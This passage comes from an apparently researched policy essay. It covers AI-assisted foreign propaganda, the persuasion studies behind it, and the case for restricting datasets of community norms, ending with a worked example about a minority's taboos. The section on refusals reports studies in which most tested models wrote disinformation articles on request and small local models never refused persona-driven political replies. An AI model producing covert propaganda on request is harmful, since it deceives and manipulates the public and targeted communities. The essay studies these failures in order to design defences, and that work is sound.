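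Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that Warner and Representative Jim Himes also discussed a classified intelligence assessment with reporters in October. The assessment apparently found plenty of influence work but no country trying to hack election systems or tamper with votes. Both men, who are Democrats, said Russia was trying to harm their party.

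These accounts all predate the vote, and they describe attempts. A fuller picture may take a long time to emerge. Intelligence agencies finished their classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but its findings reached the press only in September 2026, in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). The agencies had concluded that several countries ran influence campaigns, but found no evidence of successful interference. This is reassuring about the conduct of the election, but it does not show how many people changed their minds.

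### GoLaxy

The most ambitious claims about tailoring come from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that OpenAI's reports do not cover. It has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. In the *New York Times* in August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described a large set of GoLaxy's leaked internal documents.

According to the documents, GoLaxy's system collects social media data and builds profiles of people's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. Artificial personas use these profiles to write messages for each target and adjust the messages as the person responds. The documents describe work on Hong Kong around the national security law of 2020, and on Taiwan before its 2024 election. They also mention profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

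Benson and Goldstein concluded that AI propaganda had moved from crude bot networks to persuasion that could adapt to individuals, and that the United States needed to respond urgently. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing psychological profiling, and said it had done no work on Hong Kong or elections.

The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy, a company with links to the Chinese state, wanted to offer this service, but much weaker evidence that the service worked. Firms have an incentive to exaggerate when describing their products to clients, as Cambridge Analytica did. No published figures compare GoLaxy's tailored messages with generic ones or show that anyone in Hong Kong or Taiwan changed their mind.

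The documents mostly describe microtargeting, since the profiles are of individuals. In the largest survey experiment, giving a chatbot personal information added less than half a percentage point to its persuasive effect. GoLaxy may have had richer data than those researchers, and its personas could return to the same person over weeks, but it would also have needed targets to keep talking to strangers. The profiles might be more useful for choosing whom to approach or for finding material to embarrass a critic, neither of which an experiment on persuasion would measure.

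### Propaganda tested on readers

Two studies measured how readers responded to AI propaganda, using text from real campaigns. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein, who also led the 2023 forecast, and four colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.

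| What people read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

Articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83% of the effect of the original propaganda. With a small amount of human work, they could match the originals: a fluent English speaker improved the prompts or discarded articles that missed the point.

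The effects are large partly because most people know little about such claims and have no settled view of them, and partly because the researchers asked for opinions right after people read the article. Nobody tailored the GPT-3 articles to a community, so the study supports the case for generic messages. It shows that a cheap language model could nearly replace a foreign propagandist in 2021, when the researchers ran the survey, but it did not test whether knowledge of the readers would have helped.

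In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site copied articles from other sites with few changes until September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite them. Its daily output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from before and after the switch to 880 American adults, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

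The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects without losing quality. This result fits the 2023 forecast that language models would make propaganda cheaper, but gives no sign that the models made each article more convincing. Because the study follows one website over time, some of the growth could have come from new money or staff around the same date. A wider range of subjects might help a fake outlet look real, much as the Internet Research Agency's harmless filler did, but the survey tested single articles and would not have detected this effect.

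### Local conditions

Researchers who conducted 93 interviews in six countries found that local conditions shaped how elites used AI propaganda more than technical capacity did, so better technology does not automatically lead to more of it. If that is right, a new norm model would make little difference where elites see no advantage in AI propaganda or already have people who do the work well. It might make more difference to outsiders, who lack those people. Interviews can explain why elites chose a tool, but they can't establish its effect on an audience.

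### What the record leaves out

*AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes companies' threat reports as a glimpse of how foreign operators are changing their tactics. OpenAI can read what operators type into ChatGPT, which gives it an unusual view of their plans and internal reports, but it can't see what they do with models on their own computers. The Chinese law enforcement user described local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The attack on Takaichi did appear online, but OpenAI couldn't trace any of its text to its own systems.

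Operators who profile communities seriously may be especially likely to work this way, because a careful operator would avoid running a specialised norm model on an American company's servers. The absence of norm models from OpenAI's reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses them.

The record also overrepresents clumsy operations. Linvill said that using ChatGPT as a shortcut for internal reports had helped get the Russian operators in Latin America caught. If, hypothetically, half of 100 campaigns blended in well, and investigators caught 10% of those and 60% of the rest, they would catch 5 campaigns that blended in and 30 that did not. Clumsy campaigns would then make up about 86% of known cases but only half of all campaigns. Investigators would miss most of the campaigns that used knowledge of community norms to stay hidden.

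The evidence on reach is still useful despite this bias, because a campaign that reached millions of people and changed many of their minds would be hard to hide completely, even if nobody could say who ran it. But an operator who won over a forum of a few thousand people, or quietly drove a local critic out of public life, might leave nothing for a platform or a pollster to notice.

Fewer people may also be looking for these campaigns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration scaled back efforts to limit foreign disinformation in American elections. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms. Investigators often depend on each other's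 leads; OpenAI, for instance, began its inquiry into the African articles after a tip from Meta. A year with few published cases could therefore reflect either less activity by operators or less sharing among investigators.

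## Limiting misuse while keeping research on culture open

A restriction on norm models also affects people who have nothing to do with propaganda. Most of the campaigns that have been exposed reached few readers, and OpenAI's reports on them mention no norm model. A restriction that greatly hinders researchers therefore needs a strong justification. The best justification is protecting small groups whose norms an outsider could use to expose or disgrace their members.

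### Who needs norm models

Developers need data on norms to find out whether a chatbot imposes one culture's values on everyone. In Jeripity Venkata's study, models gave Nigerian users far more individualist advice than Nigerian survey answers would suggest. Without those surveys, nobody could have measured the gap or checked whether a newer model had closed it.

Other uses are more practical. A health service that wants more women to attend cancer screening has to know whether they are willing to see a male doctor and whom they ask for advice first. A translator has to know that a joke about a green hat could insult a Chinese reader. Volunteer moderators could use a model such as ValueScope to see which tone their members reward before writing a rule about tone.

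Related tools could help investigators find propaganda. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores English text on 15 kinds of persuasive language, such as evidence, urgency and appeals to authority. For many of these, the score is 1 − *e*^(−0.5*r*), where *r* is the number of matching words and phrases per 100 words. Two matches per 100 words score 0.63, and each further match adds less. An investigator could compare the scores of suspicious posts with those of a forum's usual posts. The software doesn't judge whether a claim is true, and a propagandist could just as easily use it to score a draft.

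If this work stopped, the people whose norms general models predict least accurately would lose the most. They include many Nigerians and Indians, small ethnic groups such as the Tu in China, and speakers of languages with little written text, such as the Formosan languages of Taiwan's indigenous peoples. Americans who write in English would lose much less, because general models already predict their norms well.

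### Judging a countermeasure

A countermeasure is worth having if it removes a lot of uplift, burdens legitimate users little and is hard for operators to avoid. Suppose a dataset gives operators an uplift of *u*, and a share *a* of them can avoid a restriction on it. The restriction then reduces the average uplift by (1 − *a*)*u*. In the largest survey experiment, personal information added 0.43 points to a chatbot's effect. A rule against using such information would reduce that average gain by less than 0.1 points if four in five operators ignored it.

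### Conditions of use and documentation

Ziems and colleagues require anyone who wants NormBank to complete a data use agreement. Users must confirm that they understand the norms describe behaviour and are not advice. They also agree not to use the data for malicious purposes, "including (but not limited to): mockery, discrimination, and hate speech". The list doesn't mention covert persuasion, but "not limited to" means the ban could still cover it.

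Signing the agreement takes an honest researcher a minute, but it barely limits what a state agency gains, because a covert operator can sign and lie. It may have more effect on firms with a reputation to protect. If journalists found that the pesticide company had signed it, the company might face a legal claim as well as a scandal.

Stricter terms can hurt honest users more than dishonest ones. Under FormosanBank's *Terms of Use*, many of its Formosan-language texts are available only for non-commercial use. This restriction could stop a company from building a translation app for speakers of those languages, but a government propaganda office sells nothing and would ignore the restriction anyway. Vytautas Magnus University in Lithuania wrote the *NewGenLTU openRAIL-D License* (2026) to keep later uses of its datasets open and responsible. Licences of this kind would be more useful if they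 explicitly prohibited covert influence, since nobody could then claim to have misunderstood them.

Documentation does little to reduce the help a dataset gives to influence operators, but it prevents honest mistakes. NormBank's ethics statement says that the annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022. Ziems and colleagues also released the annotators' answers to surveys on politics and moral values, so users can see whose judgements the norms reflect. A developer who reads this will know not to rely on the data for a clinic in Cambodia. An operator can read it too, but gains little from learning that a dataset is unsuitable. Ethics statements could also name the most likely abuse, so that reviewers have something specific to check.

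### Consent of the communities described

Ziems and colleagues encourage people who work with NormBank to let those affected by a norm control how it is audited. Asking for a community's consent would go further, because the community could also refuse. Members know which facts are harmless and which could get someone arrested or disowned, a difference an outside researcher can easily miss.

Researchers cannot ask every member of a community for permission to record its norms. If they ask only religious leaders, the leaders may block a record of taboos that younger members want to discuss, or approve one that exposes gay members. Researchers should therefore ask people in different positions, and ask them separately.

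Getting a community's consent can take months, and an operator who doesn't care about consent can still copy a public forum. Consent protects only what members would have to tell someone, such as a taboo they explain in an interview, so fairness is a better reason for seeking it than security.

### Coarser releases and vetted access

Researchers can publish part of a dataset and limit the rest to approved people. About a quarter of NormBank's norms mention a person's religion, ethnicity or a similar trait, so its makers could have held those back and published the rest. Researchers can also replace the name of a small community with a broader label, but a nurse treating a Tu patient would learn little from a norm for "ethnic minorities in China".

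In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) chose to require vetting for access to a collection of AI-written disinformation. Researchers who work on AI safety, transparency or responsible development can request it. Someone has to handle these requests for years, and journalists or members of the community may find it harder than professors to get approval.

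A determined operator could apply through a real scientist, which would be easy for a firm like GoLaxy that has links to a research institute. Vetting is still a bigger obstacle than a tick box, because applicants have to give a name and a reason that someone can check.

It also works only for data that nobody has published yet. The Stanford group behind NormBank lists another collection, SALT-NLP's *CultureBank*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. The listing includes about 23,000 entries and several related models. If a group withdrew a public collection like this, anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy.

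### Testing uplift before release

Before releasing a dataset, researchers could measure how much it helps outsiders imitate the community. One group of outsiders would write posts using the dataset and a chatbot, while another would use the same chatbot and a few hundred recent public posts. Community members who had agreed to take part would then try to tell the outsiders' posts from genuine ones.

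If half of the posts written without the dataset pass as genuine, the researchers need about 170 independent judgements of each kind of post to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% among posts written with it. A study of that size is feasible, but detecting a one-point increase in persuasion would require thousands of participants, more than many communities could supply.

An operator can't avoid this test, because it happens before the operator has the data. But the test removes uplift only if the researchers withhold something when the result is bad. They would also need to decide beforehand what counts as bad, since people who have spent years on a dataset will want to publish it.

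### When a chatbot already knows the norms

Restricting a dataset does little to prevent misuse if general models can supply the same information. For example, human checkers judged the output of even an old version of GPT-3 correct more often than NormBank's own entries. Restricting access to NormBank would therefore inconvenience researchers and barely hinder someone running an influence operation.

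This objection is convincing for the everyday norms of large, well-documented societies, but much weaker for a small or persecuted group, where a dataset might be the only written source. Members may have avoided writing their norms down because outsiders would use the record as evidence against them. A dataset can also do harm without being used to persuade anyone. For example, a list of the signs by which members of a banned religion recognise each other would help the police or a mob find them.

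Publishing a dataset can also put its contents into later chatbots. He and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on taboos learned more of them. If a developer trained a general chatbot on a published list, the chatbot could repeat it to anyone, and it would have that knowledge only because the list was released.

### Refusals and account bans

Companies can train chatbots to refuse requests for propaganda. Leite and colleagues tested how well this worked in eight models, most of them from 2024. They requested articles supporting 324 false stories, in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Some requests were generic, and others named one of 150 kinds of reader, defined by country, generation and political leaning.

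The models wrote the article without any warning in 78% of the generic requests and 82% of the personalised ones. Personalisation raised this rate by at most about 10 percentage points for any single model, and lowered it slightly for one. The safeguards were therefore weak even when the request named no audience. If developers closed the gap between the two kinds of request, an operator could still get the generic article, and generic messages produce most of the persuasive effect in survey experiments.

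The models didn't always tailor the text well either. Human annotators examined 270 articles that had got past the safeguards and judged 44% of them personalised, ranging from 19% for Ukrainian readers to 62% for Brazilian readers. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as personalised. The researchers' software gave the best models scores above 85%. These figures don't show whether the text would persuade anyone.

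Newer models may refuse more often, but questions about norms are usually innocent. A nurse and a propagandist might both ask what would offend an older Muslim reader in Kenya, and a chatbot can't tell them apart. Refusing would probably hurt the nurse more, because the propagandist can switch to another model. Developers would do better to answer questions about culture and refuse requests for deception, such as a false identity for the author. Such refusals may not stop a campaign, though. ChatGPT refused to plan the one against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

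Account bans have a similar weakness, since an operator can open a new account or run a model on its own computer. They are still useful because the investigation before a ban can reveal who is behind a campaign and how it works. But to investigate, the company has to examine what its customers type. That may worry dissidents, and scholars who study propaganda could lose their accounts by mistake.

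### Looking for coordinated behaviour

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) argues that defenders should spend less effort on restricting access to models and more on finding coordinated campaigns. He tested four small models that run on ordinary hardware, including one built into a web browser. Each model wrote replies to 180 posts from r/ChangeMyView in the voices of eight invented characters, such as an empathetic moderate and a sarcastic far-right commenter.

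None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, so the true refusal rate is probably below about 0.03% (3 divided by the number of replies). Another run of a small model typically rated the replies above 4 out of 5 for how well they fitted their characters. The far-left and far-right characters also became more extreme in an argument. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of their replies were extreme when they answered a post directly, compared with 69% to 85% when they answered someone else's counter-argument.

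Some of the models that Leite and colleagues tested were even smaller, and they did sometimes refuse. Leite and colleagues asked for articles supporting known falsehoods, while Olejnik asked for opinions, which probably explains much of the difference. An influence operation can often succeed using only opinions, so safeguards against false stories wouldn't stop it.

Olejnik recommends tracing accounts across platforms and shutting down the infrastructure they share, such as account farms and scheduling tools. He also suggests looking for accounts whose views and style stay suspiciously consistent. This method is worth testing, but he didn't compare his characters with real people, and many real activists are consistent too. One of the four models that wrote the replies also rated them, so it may have favoured its own.

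His argument applies better to models than to data. Anyone can download a small model, but it won't contain a taboo that nobody has written down. Once someone records such taboos, it can be worth limiting the record to vetted users, even where limiting access to models is not worthwhile.

When a platform ignores coordination, a campaign can continue even as its advertisements are removed, as happened around Hungary's election in April 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 political advertisements for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta removed advertisements one at a time, but the page's operators kept republishing the same content, in 96% of the observed cases by the day after the previous advertisement ended. Google removed none of 15 similar advertisements that monitors reported. Action against the page and its videos would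 have been harder to evade and would have had little effect on honest advertisers.

### Why platforms can't simply scan for propaganda

A platform might try to catch foreign accounts by their language. Feehan tested this with software trained on the moral language, emotion and partisan words in American Twitter accounts. When set to catch 70% to 90% of the Russian accounts, one version also flagged nearly all the American politicians and politically engaged users, and more than 70% of ordinary users.

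Russian accounts are also rare, which makes the errors worse. Suppose they make up a share *p* of all accounts, and the software flags a share *t* of them and a share *f* of everyone else. The share of flagged accounts that are really Russian is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 1,000 of a network's million accounts were Russian, software that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 70% of the rest would flag 800 Russian accounts and about 699,000 innocent ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would still flag about 10,000 innocent accounts, and about 7% of all flagged accounts would be Russian.

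An operator with a good norm model would make this even harder, because its posts would resemble those of real members. Those members would then suffer most from the mistakes. Feehan suggests using language only to help investigators decide where to look, together with evidence such as posting rhythms and links between accounts. Real campaigners also coordinate, so a person should check the evidence before a platform bans anyone.

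### Limits on targeted advertising

European Union law restricts microtargeting. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bars platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Under Regulation 2024/900, political advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected it from those people with their explicit consent, and they may not use profiles based on sensitive data.

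EU rules require political advertisements to carry a label and state who paid, how much, and which audience the advertiser targeted, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. These rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) notes that they also cover sponsors outside the EU.

The EU's political advertising rules have badly hurt legitimate campaigns. Meta called the requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and stopped carrying such advertisements there that October. Google also left the market. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that Germany's mainstream parties lost the most. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75%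 of political advertising spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much.

Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, is less gloomy. He thinks the 2026 campaigns in eastern Germany became more varied without the advertisements, but also that platforms' algorithms, which he says reward populism, became more important. Neither account can separate the effect of the missing advertisements from that of other changes. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that politicians were still advertising on Meta despite its own ban.

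These laws do very little to reduce the advantage operators gain from tailoring posts to a community. The Internet Research Agency's Army of Jesus page didn't need data on anyone's religion, because Christians chose to follow it. The pesticide company's comments on r/askscience wouldn't count as advertisements. The laws may be worth having to protect privacy, but they don't apply to an operator who writes unpaid posts.

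Better records may help investigators more. On 12 October 2026 the European Commission launched a pilot public repository of online political advertisements, though covert sponsors are unlikely to declare theirs. It then invited interested groups to a meeting on 4 November to review early experience with the Political Advertising Regulation (*Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, 2026). The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to assess risks and give researchers access to data. But the Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the act had not yet made it clearer how well platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems.

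### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in seriously harmful ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers harm to groups as well as individuals. It took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has had formal powers to investigate and enforce the ban since 2 August 2026. An amendment delayed some of the act's other duties that summer, but the ban still applies, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

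Proving a breach would be difficult. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists several conditions that must all be met, including a manipulative technique, a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely harm. Few exposed campaigns have left evidence of the last two. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a norm model that only advises a human writer.

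A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban does not list religion or ethnicity, but *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the act, gives ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people whose situation may make them vulnerable. The recital also says that common, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. A health charity that tailors an honest leaflet to a community should therefore be safe.

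New transparency rules started to apply in August 2026 as well. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that chatbots must tell users they are AI and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Olejnik points out that malicious operators are unlikely to comply. The act could deter a company that sells influence services in Europe, but can do little about a foreign intelligence agency that runs an open model on its own computers.

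### Warning the audience

Warnings can protect people without the operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short text explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing or another political question with a chatbot that tried to change their view, and some of them saw the warning first.

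| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion without a warning | 8.4 points | 0.5 to 16.3 |
| Reduction in that change, as a percentage | 48.1% | 36.8% to 59.5% |
| Reduction in that change, in points | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.4 |
| Fall in general trust in AI | 0.8 points | −0.7 to 2.4 |

The reduction in points is well below half of 8.4 because the researchers averaged each figure separately across topics, and the topics varied widely. Even so, 2.1 points is almost five times what personal information added in the largest survey experiment. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The fall in trust could easily be due to chance, so the warning doesn't seem to have made people distrust AI in general.

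The result would carry over poorly to r/askscience. The participants knew they were talking to an AI and saw the warning just before the conversation, whereas the pesticide company's readers would think they were reading a graduate student. Warning the forum that some members are fake might make readers more careful, but it could also make them distrust real students. Moderators would probably hinder the company more by checking the credentials of anyone claiming to be a scientist. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions right after the conversation and did not test whether the warning makes people resist accurate advice, such as a chatbot's correction of a vaccine myth.

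A longer lesson may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who spent about 15 minutes role-playing a language model being trained became less susceptible to AI persuasion. They also reported knowing more about AI, but this didn't explain the effect, so it isn't clear which part of the lesson worked.

### An example: a dataset of taboos in a minority community

Suppose a university has interviewed members of a religious minority of 40,000 people and recorded 1,000 of its taboos. Most members live under a hostile government, and others have fled abroad. Hospitals in the countries they fled to want the data, and so do chatbot developers.

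To find out which taboos chatbots have already learned, the researchers ask four differently worded yes-or-no questions about each one. A model that guessed would get all four right only one time in 16. The chatbots have learned 600 of the taboos, mostly about food, greetings and clothing. Members from different parts of the community then sort the other 400. They consider 340 harmless and useful to outsiders, such as a rule about who may touch a patient's head. The remaining 60 could expose or disgrace someone, with 20 revealing how members recognise each other in secret and 40 concerning acts for which a family might disown a relative.

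Next, the researchers test how well outsiders can imitate members. When outsiders have a chatbot and recent public posts to work from, what they write passes as genuine 50% of the time. Giving them all 1,000 taboos as well raises the figure to 66%. If the 60 sensitive taboos are left out, it is 53%, and the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

| Option | Uplift removed | Cost to legitimate users | How an operator could avoid it |
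|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything with conditions of use | Almost none | Almost none | Sign the agreement and lie |
| Publish 940 and vet access to 60 | Most | Delays for a few researchers | Apply under false pretences or steal the file |
| Publish 940 and delete 60 | Nearly all | Scholars lose the 60 entries | Pay a member for the information |
| Publish nothing | All | Hospitals and developers lose 340 entries they can't get from a chatbot | Pay a member for the information |

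The university should publish the 940 entries, with conditions of use that forbid covert influence and harassment. It should offer vetted access to the 40 entries about disowned relatives, which scholars of family life may need, if the people who described them agree. It should delete the 20 recognition signs, because nurses and developers don't need them and the hostile government could steal them even from a private file.

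The researchers can release more later, but they can't take back what they have published. The choice would be harder if the 340 everyday entries had produced most of the uplift, because the same facts would help both hospitals and impostors. In that case, the university could give those entries directly to hospitals and leave them out of the public version.
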